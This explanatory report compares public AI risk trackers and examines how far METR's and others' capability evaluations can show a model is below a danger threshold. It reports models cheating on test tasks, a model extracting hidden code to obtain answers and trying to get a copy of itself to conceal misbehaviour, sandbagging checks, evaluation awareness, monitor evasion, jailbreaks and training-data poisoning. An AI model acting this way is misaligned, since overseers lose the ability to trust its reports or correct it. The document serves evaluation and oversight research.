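The two weapons benchmarks test knowledge that an attacker would find useful, but not whether anyone could make a weapon. ChemBench covers chemistry in general. The virology test is more relevant to the threat because it covers practical troubleshooting. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* page justifies the focus on viruses by arguing that one class of them is the most likely source of a catastrophe.

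METR's time horizon only partly measures long-horizon planning, which Shevlane and colleagues describe as including adapting to adversaries and unfamiliar settings. METR's tasks are self-contained, but METR points out that most projects that take people months require them to work with others. An agent could in principle reach a 40-hour time horizon without having to plan around another person.

### Why 100% does not mean takeover

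Three days after the launch, a reader asked what the percentages on TakeOverBench's main graph were percentages of, and whether a benchmark projected to reach 100% in a year meant a takeover in a year. Otto replied that 100% does "not really" mean a takeover. He explained that nobody knows at what level of capability a takeover becomes possible, because none has happened and the world is complicated.

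A model could get a perfect score on a benchmark without being dangerous, because the danger depends on what else is needed to cause harm. For example, it could answer every ChemBench question correctly without removing any important obstacle to causing harm. A model could also become dangerous while scoring well below 100%, since experts can do real virology and still get most of the virology questions wrong.

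The scenario pages are worded less carefully. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving* page presents its narrative as one possibility among many, but also claims that takeover scenarios like this one "become possible" once AIs have the capabilities it lists. The pages on persuasion and collusion repeat the claim. None of these pages gives a level at which an AI would "have" a capability, so nobody can use the scores to tell whether the condition has been met, and the claim can't be shown to be wrong.

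The missing levels also make it impossible to combine the capability scores into one score for a scenario. Collusion requires three capabilities, which scored 85%, 23% and 12% in April. Their average is 40%, but an AI might need all three, in which case the weakest would set the limit. The capability that scored 12% may not be the weakest, because the three scores use different scales.

Otto acknowledges that researchers still need better accounts of how a takeover could happen, then a red line for each capability in each account, and then evidence that a benchmark can detect when a model crosses it. The Existential Risk Observatory has begun a project on the first step with MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute. The home page carries a disclaimer that some scores may not reflect the actual capability and that some experts may doubt particular scenarios.

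### Scores from old models

Three of the nine scores were 13 months old in April 2026. Two of those were for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the site had no scores on the same tests for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out a year later and has about 12 times the time horizon. The planning row was also out of date. It still showed Claude Opus 4.5 at 12%, but Opus 4.6 would have scored 30%.

New models usually do better than old ones, so outdated scores tend to make AI look less capable than it is. They also distort comparisons between capabilities. Persuasion is at 60% and situational awareness is at 85%, but the gap may come more from which models people tested than from how difficult each task is for AI. Gemini 2.0 Flash has the highest persuasion score on the list, and most of the other six models were small or cheap even when they were new.

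A projection from an old score can hide the fact that nobody has run the test recently, because the line continues smoothly through the missing months. TakeOverBench handles this fairly well by showing each score's age in months. When the site launched, Otto also complained that no one had run RepliBench for almost a year, and asked for more effort to run existing benchmarks on new models. The site is useful as a list of tests that should be rerun, whether or not its scenarios are right.

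### Would companies train for these scores?

The makers announced TakeOverBench on the forum LessWrong in a post titled *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*. One reader called TakeOverBench the one benchmark nobody should want companies to optimise for. Another asked why the makers were confident that less cautious companies wouldn't optimise for it anyway, and offered to bet on either side at 73%.

The makers replied that companies mostly pursue what makes money, and that skill with biological weapons doesn't. Benchmarks that test commercially valuable skills, such as METR's, already attract this kind of training. TakeOverBench mainly tracks existing tests, so a company could train for them whether or not the site existed.

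The last of these points is the strongest. The point about weapons is weaker than it looks, because TakeOverBench doesn't test weapon-making. It tests chemistry and virology, and a company that sells AI to drug developers has good reason to want high scores on those tests.

None of the replies addresses how such training would affect TakeOverBench's own numbers. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 METR tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models' time horizons rose during 2025, and noted that the tasks' topics are public. A company that trained on similar tasks could raise its model's time horizon without making the model much better at anything else. TakeOverBench would then show progress toward takeover even though there had been very little.

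The makers also argued that any harm has to be weighed against the benefit of a better-informed public. They cited a rise in public awareness of existential risk from AI from about 8% to 24%, and hoped that further increases would make a global safety treaty possible. They admitted that it wasn't obvious whether the benefit outweighs the harm. That depends partly on whether visitors understand the site. The makers surveyed 15 people with a technical background and decided not to change much, because almost all could say what the site tracks. But the survey question they described was about what the site measures, not what a score of 100% would mean, which is what had confused the reader who wrote in.

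## What do the other public trackers measure?

TakeOverBench tracks what models can do, so a model gets the same score whether or not it would refuse to help a criminal. Other public trackers take refusals and safeguards into account, grade the companies that build the models, or forecast the probability of a catastrophe. Two trackers can therefore give opposite impressions of the same model and both be correct.

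In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 held three of TakeOverBench's nine records. A few months earlier, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* had called it the safest frontier model of the time. The Center, which helped develop the Virology Capabilities Test, runs a public AI Dashboard that compares models, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score on the dashboard's "risk capabilities index". Despite its name, the index must also depend on how a model behaves, because a model this capable would hardly come last in a ranking of ability alone.

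### Concordia AI's Risk Index

Concordia AI, which devised a scheme of red and yellow lines with Shanghai AI Laboratory, launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. The platform compares models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four domains: cyber-offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each domain, Concordia scores a model's capability and safety separately, then combines the scores into a Risk Index that rises with capability and falls with safety.

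Concordia measures biological capability with tests such as LAB-Bench and BioLP-bench. In its first report, covering the third quarter of 2025, four models outperformed the human experts on BioLP-bench. On LAB-Bench's questions about DNA and protein sequences, the best model, GPT-5, scored 71.5%, while the experts scored 79%.

For biological safety, Concordia measures how often models refuse harmful requests, and the results depend heavily on the benchmark. On SciKnowEval, 40% of the models refused more than 80% of harmful prompts. On SOSBench-Bio, only 15% did, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. A model's safety score could therefore change a lot if Concordia gave one of these benchmarks more weight.

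Concordia also tests models against 31 kinds of jailbreak, which are ways of wording a request so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. Only 40% of the models scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting them, and only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently. Both families had low Risk Indices in all four domains, even though they included some of the most capable models in the comparison.

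An AI acting on its own has no dangerous request to refuse, so for loss of control Concordia uses honesty as its safety measure instead, reasoning that a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 on MASK, an honesty benchmark, and 30% scored below 50. These scores partly cover deception, which TakeOverBench's makers dropped from their list, but they are an indirect measure because a model could answer honestly in a test and lie when it had something to gain.

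### How two trackers can rank models in opposite order

The effect of safeguards is easiest to see with a simple invented formula, which has the same general shape as a combined index:

index = capability × (100 − safety) / 100

Both scores run from 0 to 100. Model A is very capable and well protected, while model B is less capable and poorly protected.

| Model (invented) | Capability | Safety | Combined index | Index with the safeguards removed |
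|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | 8 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 30 | 50 |

A tracker that measured only capability would rank model A as more dangerous, but the combined index rates model B as almost four times as risky. The two would tie if A's safety score fell from 90 to 62.5.

The better ranking depends on who might misuse the model and how they would get it. Someone who types questions into a public chatbot has to deal with its safeguards, so the combined index is more relevant. A thief who steals a model's weights can remove the safeguards, so A is the bigger worry. Anyone can do the same with an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, so an index that counts refusals in an open-weight model's favor will make it look safer than it is. Concordia found that open-weight models generally had about the same capability and safety scores as proprietary ones, although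 they scored notably lower in biology.

For a well-protected model, a combined index also responds much more to changes in safety than to changes in capability. If a new jailbreak cut A's safety score from 90 to 80, its index would double to 16. No gain in capability could double it, since A already scores 80 out of 100. People who saw the index jump could therefore mistake a real loss of protection for an alarming advance in AI.

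### What rose in the first year

Over the year before Concordia's first report, the highest Risk Index of any model rose by 31% in cyber-offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. These figures track the highest score so far, which can't go down. If one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards while every other company's models become safer, the highest score still rises.

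The differences between families suggest that something like this may have happened in some of them. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok models, as did biological risk for Tencent's Hunyuan models. For DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models, risk rose early in the year and then fell in every domain except loss of control. The 50% figure does not show that a typical model became 50% more likely to escape human control.

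Another, more general cause was that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, scored much higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety. Under the invented formula, the index rises in proportion to capability if safety stays the same, so a company whose models become more capable has to improve its safeguards just to keep its index where it was.

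The Risk Index doesn't estimate the probability of harm. A 38% rise in the biological index can't be converted into expected deaths, so a regulator couldn't use it to check whether a model was within a limit on expected deaths.

Even the capability scores depend on who runs the test. In Concordia's tests, no model scored above 40% on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges. TakeOverBench lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models Concordia compared, at 55%. Differences in tools, number of attempts or supporting software could explain the gap. Concordia tests every model itself, which should make its comparison between models fairer, but its scores may understate what a determined user could get out of the best ones.

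### The 2026 editions

Concordia AI published its report for the first quarter of 2026 in May. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, summarised the report as showing that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. If that is right, better refusals can partly offset a model's growing ability to help with a biological weapon, but nothing similar is offsetting the abilities relevant to takeover.

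Version 2.0 of the platform came out on 19 July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In August, Concordia announced the results under the headline "risk indices rise severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold". By comparison, the biggest one-year increase in the first report was 50%.

The headline doesn't identify the threshold or the models, or separate changes in the models from changes in the method. The method could matter a great deal, since changing it sharply moved METR's and TakeOverBench's figures for models that had not changed. In the invented formula, a capability score that starts at 50 can at most double, so a severalfold rise in the index would require a fall in safety as well, or a change in how the tracker calculates the index. Scoring the 2025 models by the new method and comparing them with the 2026 models would settle this. Until someone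 does that, the headline is a good reason to look into the new results, but it doesn't measure how much riskier AI became.

If the threshold applies to the Risk Index, crossing it also means something different from crossing a company's capability threshold. A developer could bring its model back below the index threshold by training it to refuse more requests. Under a typical frontier safety framework, the model would still be over the capability threshold, and the extra refusals would be part of the required response to crossing it.

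### Shanghai AI Laboratory's zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory places each model in a green, yellow or red zone for each risk, depending on whether the model has passed the early-warning line, the intolerable line or neither. It doesn't combine its results into one number.

The laboratory's July 2025 report put no model in a red zone. Every model stayed below the yellow line for cyber-offence and uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for self-replication or strategic deception, and most models were in it for persuasion. The researchers could not rule out that most models also belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and thought they would need more detailed threat modelling to say anything stronger. They could draw firmer conclusions about self-replication than about biology because they could watch an agent attempt to replicate itself,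 but had to rely on questions and answers for biology.

The February 2026 report added harder tests, including 17 complex hacking scenarios. It found that recent reasoning models were significantly more persuasive than earlier generations. In one experiment on deception, researchers contaminated 1–5% of a model's training data, and the model became dishonest on subjects unrelated to the contaminated data. A business that buys a model and trains it further on its own slightly flawed data may therefore end up with a less honest model than the one the tracker tested.

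The researchers also studied what they call "mis-evolution", in which an agent changes for the worse as it adds to its own memory and tools. They observed agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, including agents built with the open-source software OpenClaw. This setting is closer to how people use agents than a fixed benchmark is. But the observations are hard to repeat because the other agents and their conversations keep changing, so it would be difficult to turn them into a score that a tracker could compare across models.

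### The UK institute's milestones

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the institute's own tests to track the best result any model has achieved so far, and expresses progress in terms of human experience. In 2023, the best models could do cyber tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience. In 2025, they began to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience. On software tasks that take a person an hour, the success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%.

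Policymakers can grasp these comparisons more easily than an index. But ten years of experience isn't a threshold, because the institute doesn't claim that a model becomes intolerably dangerous at that point. The comparison can also mislead when it covers only part of an expert's job. The institute found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. In the 153-person trial, however, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without it.

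### Safeguards without capability

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security weaknesses, publishes its safeguard test results separately from any measure of ability. By November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. The company takes many of the attacks it uses from public competitions in which people try to break models. Its staff write the questions and keep them private so that developers can't train on them. This protects the scores from the kind of gaming that could affect TakeOverBench, but it also means outsiders can't check whether the questions are any good.

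The biological and chemical benchmarks measure the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, the rate was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 1.4% for chemical weapons. Attackers can try more than once. If every attempt were independent, at least one of ten attempts would break Gemini 4 Neon's chemical safeguards about 44% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra's about 13% of the time. The true figures could be lower, because a company might notice repeated attempts and close the account, or higher, because a skilled attacker would learn from each failure.

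A broken safeguard is dangerous only if the model can then give the attacker useful information. A weak model might fail Gray Swan's test constantly and still be harmless. The results are therefore most informative alongside a capability score, and they matter most for models that have already done well on tests such as the VCT.

The tracker also includes a benchmark for loss of control, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. METR found the same kind of cheating in agents working inside AI companies, so people who rely on an agent can't assume that it did what it reported.

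### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies rather than models. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mostly on published policies, research and news reports, along with a survey that five of the companies completed and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer. A careful company that kept its practices secret could therefore get a poor grade.

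Existential safety was the weakest category. No company scored above a C−, and most got a D or lower. The reviewers gave the companies credit for work such as monitoring models' written reasoning and planning for loss of control, but judged it inadequate for containing a sufficiently capable system. They also marked the industry down because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line.

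Anthropic's models did well on Concordia's index, but the company got no higher than a C− for existential safety. These results are compatible because Concordia measured how current models respond to current tests, while the reviewers judged whether a company has a credible way to control much more capable models later. A company's grade can also fall when it rewrites a policy, even if its models haven't changed.

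The grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) depend on the reviewers' judgement, and Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. Other reviewers might have graded the same evidence differently, though that doesn't make these grades wrong. The third edition, from December 2025, covered eight companies, but the set changes between editions, so comparing industry averages requires checking that both cover the same companies.

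### Forecasts of catastrophe

Unlike these trackers, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) tries to estimate every week how likely a catastrophe is. Several frontier AI models search the web, read sources and submit probabilities for events such as AI-related and biological catastrophes, each with a short explanation. The institute launched the dashboard in September 2026, partly because people disagree so much about these risks. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites expert estimates of 0.3% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by mid-century.

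A risk threshold requires a probability, so AIRO comes closer to measuring risk than any capability score does. Its models also estimate how the risk would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. TakeOverBench doesn't estimate how much more dangerous the world becomes as its scores rise.

It is hard to know whether the forecasts are any good. The institute points out that the best models now approach the accuracy of superforecasters on ForecastBench, but its questions cover fairly common events and resolve fairly soon. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.3% chance and another gives it 3%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.000009 and 0.0009, both very close to the perfect score of 0, even though the second estimate was ten times the first. The models may also find human forecasts during web searches and repeat them, in which case AIRO would add little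 to the expert surveys.

Week-to-week changes in AIRO's estimates could be more useful than the absolute numbers. If the same models suddenly doubled their estimate for the same question, the reason would be worth investigating. But if the institute had replaced some of the models that week, the jump might only mean that the new ones tend to give higher estimates.

### The gap in public benchmarks

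A tracker can only follow abilities that someone has tested. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi and colleagues, August 2025) compared widely used public benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies that matter under the EU's AI rules. It found no questions about self-replication, autonomous AI development or evading human oversight. More than half of the relevant questions were about models making things up.

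The UK institute had already published one such test, RepliBench, but developers didn't routinely run it. Public trackers have since improved the coverage. TakeOverBench includes RepliBench and a test of machine-learning engineering, Shanghai AI Laboratory tests self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, and Concordia and Gray Swan both have measures for loss of control.

Coverage is still limited. Gray Swan had results for 54 models on its biological safeguards but only 20 on cheating, and TakeOverBench's self-replication score was over a year old by April 2026. Evading oversight remains the least covered of the three. Public trackers mostly test for it through honesty and cheating, which show something about how a model tends to behave but not whether it could hide from people looking for it.

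| Tracker | What it follows | Who runs the tests | How often | Does it state a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TakeOverBench | Capability | Mostly developers and benchmark makers | When its makers add new scores | None for takeover |
| Concordia AI's platform | Capability and safety, combined | Concordia AI | Several reports since late 2025 | Yes, in the 2026 results |
| Frontier AI Trends Report | Capability, compared with people | AISI | Periodic report | No, only milestones |
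| Shanghai AI Laboratory's reports | Capability and behaviour, by zone | The laboratory | July 2025 and February 2026 | Yes, yellow and red lines |
| AI Dashboard | Capability and risky behaviour | Center for AI Safety | As new models appear | No, it ranks models |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Strength of safeguards, and agents' behaviour | Gray Swan | With each new release | No |
| AI Safety Index | Companies' policies and conduct | Outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute | About twice a year | No, only grades |
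| AIRO | Forecast probability of catastrophe | AI models run by the Forecasting Research Institute | Weekly | No limit on acceptable risk |

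## Can tests show that a model is below a threshold?

A model that completes a dangerous task in a fair test can do that task, but one that fails doesn't necessarily lack the ability. It may have had the wrong tools, been given a faulty task or not tried. A developer who says that a model is below a threshold is relying on such failures, so this claim is harder to support than a claim that the model can do a dangerous task. OpenAI makes a claim of this kind in its documentation for GPT-5.6, where it states that none of the three models in the family reaches High in AI self-improvement.

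Evaluators need to check successes too. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model completed one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. But once evaluators have ruled out cheating, a success shows that the model can do the task, whereas no number of failures can show that it can't.

Even when a model tries its best, repeated failure doesn't prove that it can't do a task. If it fails five attempts out of five, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's five failures at each of METR's 20-hour projects are therefore weak evidence that it could never have finished one. Ten straight failures lower the limit to 26%, and 100 lower it to 3%, but even a 3% success rate can be dangerous if someone can keep trying.

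An easy test can show that a model is below a threshold. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work can't coach a novice through it. Passing an easy test doesn't show that a model is dangerous, so evaluators then need harder tests. In early 2025 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy offered to fund tests so demanding that a strong result would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. A model that has passed the easy tests but not a hard one could be on either side of the threshold. The strongest models are in this position in biology, because they outscore experts on written questions but nobody has shown that they can get a novice through the laboratory work.

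### Building the case

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a detailed example of how evaluators argue that a model is below a threshold. Before projecting the model's time horizon forward, METR looked for reasons why the measurement might be too low. The search produced several different values:

| How METR scored the runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Leaving out seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
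| Counting cheating as success | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Both changes | 5 hours 15 minutes |

METR found the faulty tasks by reading failed runs of an earlier version of the model. Some tasks required tools that the agent didn't have, and others had ambiguous instructions. METR acknowledges that this method is biased, because reading only failed runs would miss tasks that were too easy. To find cheating, METR ran a monitoring program over 385 runs. The program flagged 27, and staff confirmed cheating in 14 of those.

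METR thought that even a time horizon of 5 hours 15 minutes was far from concerning, but the interval around that estimate ran from 2 to 17.4 hours. If the true value had been 17.4 hours in November 2025, and time horizons had kept doubling every four to seven months, OpenAI's models would have reached roughly 30 to 40 hours by April 2026. METR's judgement that both precursors were unlikely applied only to time horizons of up to 20 hours.

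That would have required nearly all the errors to be in the same direction, so METR's conclusion was reasonable. But the conclusion that the model was below the threshold held under most plausible assumptions, not all. A developer who makes this kind of claim should say how many pessimistic assumptions could be true at once without making the claim false.

### Weak elicitation

The same model can look much less capable with different supporting software. When METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, OpenAI's programming software, it estimated a time horizon of less than an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's software. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks weren't identical. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a different style of work. An evaluator who assumed that the developer's product would bring out the model's best performance would have badly underestimated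 the model's abilities.

METR also tested whether the model would do better with more tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). It allowed 32 million for each attempt, its highest limit so far, and saw only modest gains beyond five million. This is good evidence that a higher limit wouldn't have helped with that software, but it doesn't rule out that someone will write better software.

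Evaluators can also mistake a refusal for an inability. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one, which should make it easier to distinguish refusals from inability.

To avoid underestimating a model, evaluators usually elicit its capabilities more thoroughly and ask the developer for its best methods. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. These steps help only with methods that somebody has already found, so a careful evaluator also leaves a safety margin. If later methods might triple a model's time horizon, a developer that wants to stay below METR's 40-hour warning level needs a measured horizon below about 13 hours.

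Nobody knows how large the margin should be. Open Philanthropy's list of unsolved problems included how much better prompting, software and further training improve a model, and which advances should lead a developer to retest an old one. Retesting makes sense while the developer still controls the model and can add safeguards or withdraw access, but a worrying result would come too late if the weights were already public.

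### Tests that models have outgrown

A test on which models score close to the maximum can show that they are above some level, but not how far above. METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. When it excluded the runs in which the model had cheated, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting estimate had a 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. That range extends from well below the 40-hour warning level to more than five years of full-time work.

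METR still concluded that the model didn't reach Critical in AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model wasn't significantly more capable than the best existing ones. This was probably right, but an argument from the trend assumes that there has been no sudden jump, which is one of the things the test should detect. METR's conclusion also concerned only Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two levels, so it didn't confirm OpenAI's claim that the model was below High.

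One way to improve the tests is to make them harder. Open Philanthropy wanted tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. One of its examples was FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems on which the best AI scored under 2% when the benchmark was released. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated in September 2026. METR's November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still describe AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

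Evaluators can learn more from each task by scoring how good the result is instead of recording only a pass or a fail. If the task is to make a program run faster, a graded score distinguishes a model that doubles the speed from one that makes the program ten times as fast, while a pass/fail test gives both the same result. This works only for tasks where a better result is always possible.

Faulty tasks also limit how reliable an agent can appear, which matters most for rogue replication because an AI in hiding can make few mistakes. Evaluators would need to see about 300 successes in a row to show that an agent succeeds 99% of the time. METR doesn't report time horizons at 99% reliability because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, seven of the 170 tasks looked faulty. If those seven had been impossible,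 a perfect agent would have scored 96%, and evaluators could have mistaken it for one that fails too often to survive on its own.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the measured rate of evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. These figures include only the recognition that researchers could detect, and a model might recognise a test without showing it.

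The rise doesn't show that the model performed worse on purpose, since people usually try harder when they know they are taking an exam. Awareness is a more immediate problem for tests of behaviour, because a model that knows it is being watched may behave well for that reason. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max through 30 runs of staged scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, leak information or let someone die, and the model never took the harmful option. If it recognised the scenarios as tests, those runs are weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

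A model might deliberately underperform on tests of its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily recognize METR tasks, so it checked the reasoning the model writes before acting for signs of sandbagging. It found none in 81 transcripts. A monitoring program flagged seven, but staff judged them to be false alarms.

The strength of this evidence depends on how good the program is. In an earlier trial, it caught 79% of artificial examples of a model reasoning about underperforming. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had written down such plans in three transcripts, and the program had an independent 21% chance of missing each one, it would have missed all three less than 1% of the time. So the check is good at finding underperformance that is frequent and openly planned. It is much weaker if real cases differ from the artificial ones, or if the model doesn't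 write down its plans.

METR's other research gives some support to monitoring models by reading their reasoning. In *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), monitors that could see this reasoning were highly effective at catching hidden activity when the activity itself required reasoning, largely because the model nearly always stated its plan. But METR also found that a small model trained directly against a much larger monitor could learn to fool it. METR therefore asked OpenAI whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's training had put direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and OpenAI said it hadn't.

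Evaluators can also look for hidden ability by comparing a model's score with the score they expected. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored about as well as METR expected from earlier models and the computing power used to train it. A model hiding a great deal of ability should have scored below the trend, unless its real ability was far above the trend. Further training on the test tasks might bring out hidden ability, but Open Philanthropy listed whether this works reliably as an open question.

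By June 2026, METR was reporting "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the evaluation environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, but it didn't publish a rate to compare with the 20.6%. The model also cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard software. OpenAI shared incidents with METR, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

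METR found this partly reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch misbehaviour this blatant, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR would be more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave. That reasoning is sound, but it means a clean result will become harder to interpret as models improve. METR thinks that testing a model shortly before its release can't settle the question, and that settling it would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

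### What METR could see and publish

METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks. On 12 November 2025, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the version METR was testing and said METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a draft report two days later.

Much of the argument depended on statements from OpenAI that METR assumed were true and didn't verify. OpenAI said that it hadn't suppressed the relevant abilities, that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results, and that it didn't rely on the model for critical safety work or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report before publication. Both sides informally understood this to be a check for confidential information, and METR says its conclusions didn't change as a result. But OpenAI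 could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, which covered its investigation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It could read the unedited reasoning of the companies' internal models, and none of the companies had the right to approve the industry-wide report. METR found that agents could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but not make them highly robust.

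Each company could also redact its own non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could leave the project unannounced until it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and dropped out. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also admits that its need for good relations with companies influenced its decisions, and one reader of the summary commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

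METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its list of assessments had no second edition in late October, and none seems to have appeared since. The new terms also didn't become standard straight away. A month after the Frontier Risk Report, METR again needed OpenAI's approval for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

| METR's assessment | What METR had to work with | The company's control over publication |
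|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | The model, some of its reasoning, and OpenAI's unverified statements | Review and approval |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and information from four companies | Redaction and silent exit, but no approval |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, its reasoning, and information from OpenAI | Review and approval |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report only | Veto and redaction, neither of which Anthropic used |
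| Speed of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and interviews | Redaction, which METR could disclose |

The fourth row refers to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a fairly light review.

### When the outside reviewer disagrees

An outside reviewer can agree that a model is safe but reject the developer's argument for that conclusion. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked that AI might speed up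 research substantially before automating all of it.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but evidence that appears only after release can't help a company decide whether to release a model.

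More access can also change the conclusion. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached its threshold for accelerating research (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). Drawing on 11 weeks inside the company, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Someone who saw only the public models and report would have had little basis for challenging Anthropic's claim.

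### Standards for outside testing

METR's staff have contributed to two proposed standards. STREAM sets out what companies should publish to show that their evaluations were rigorous, and in late 2025 it covered only chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. In October 2026, METR also proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, publish on time, and disclose where the developer limited their access or redacted their findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

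Anthropic adopted some of these ideas the next day. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access much like an employee's. Reuters reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risk. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted information.

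Rules like these would fix some of the weaknesses in METR's earlier assessments. Readers could see how hard evaluators had tried to bring out a model's abilities, and a company couldn't quietly suppress a finding it disliked. Private interviews would let evaluators check some of what a developer tells them. But these rules wouldn't make the tests harder or show whether a model had performed as well as it could.

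*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a related objection to talk of "auditing" and "verifying" companies' safety claims. An auditor needs an agreed method and a precise claim to check, and research on loss of control has neither. Companies report results on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks researchers can't develop proper standards if they have to rely on other people's undisclosed reasoning. This is a strong argument for publishing more evidence, though Anthropic worries that doing so would help its rivals.

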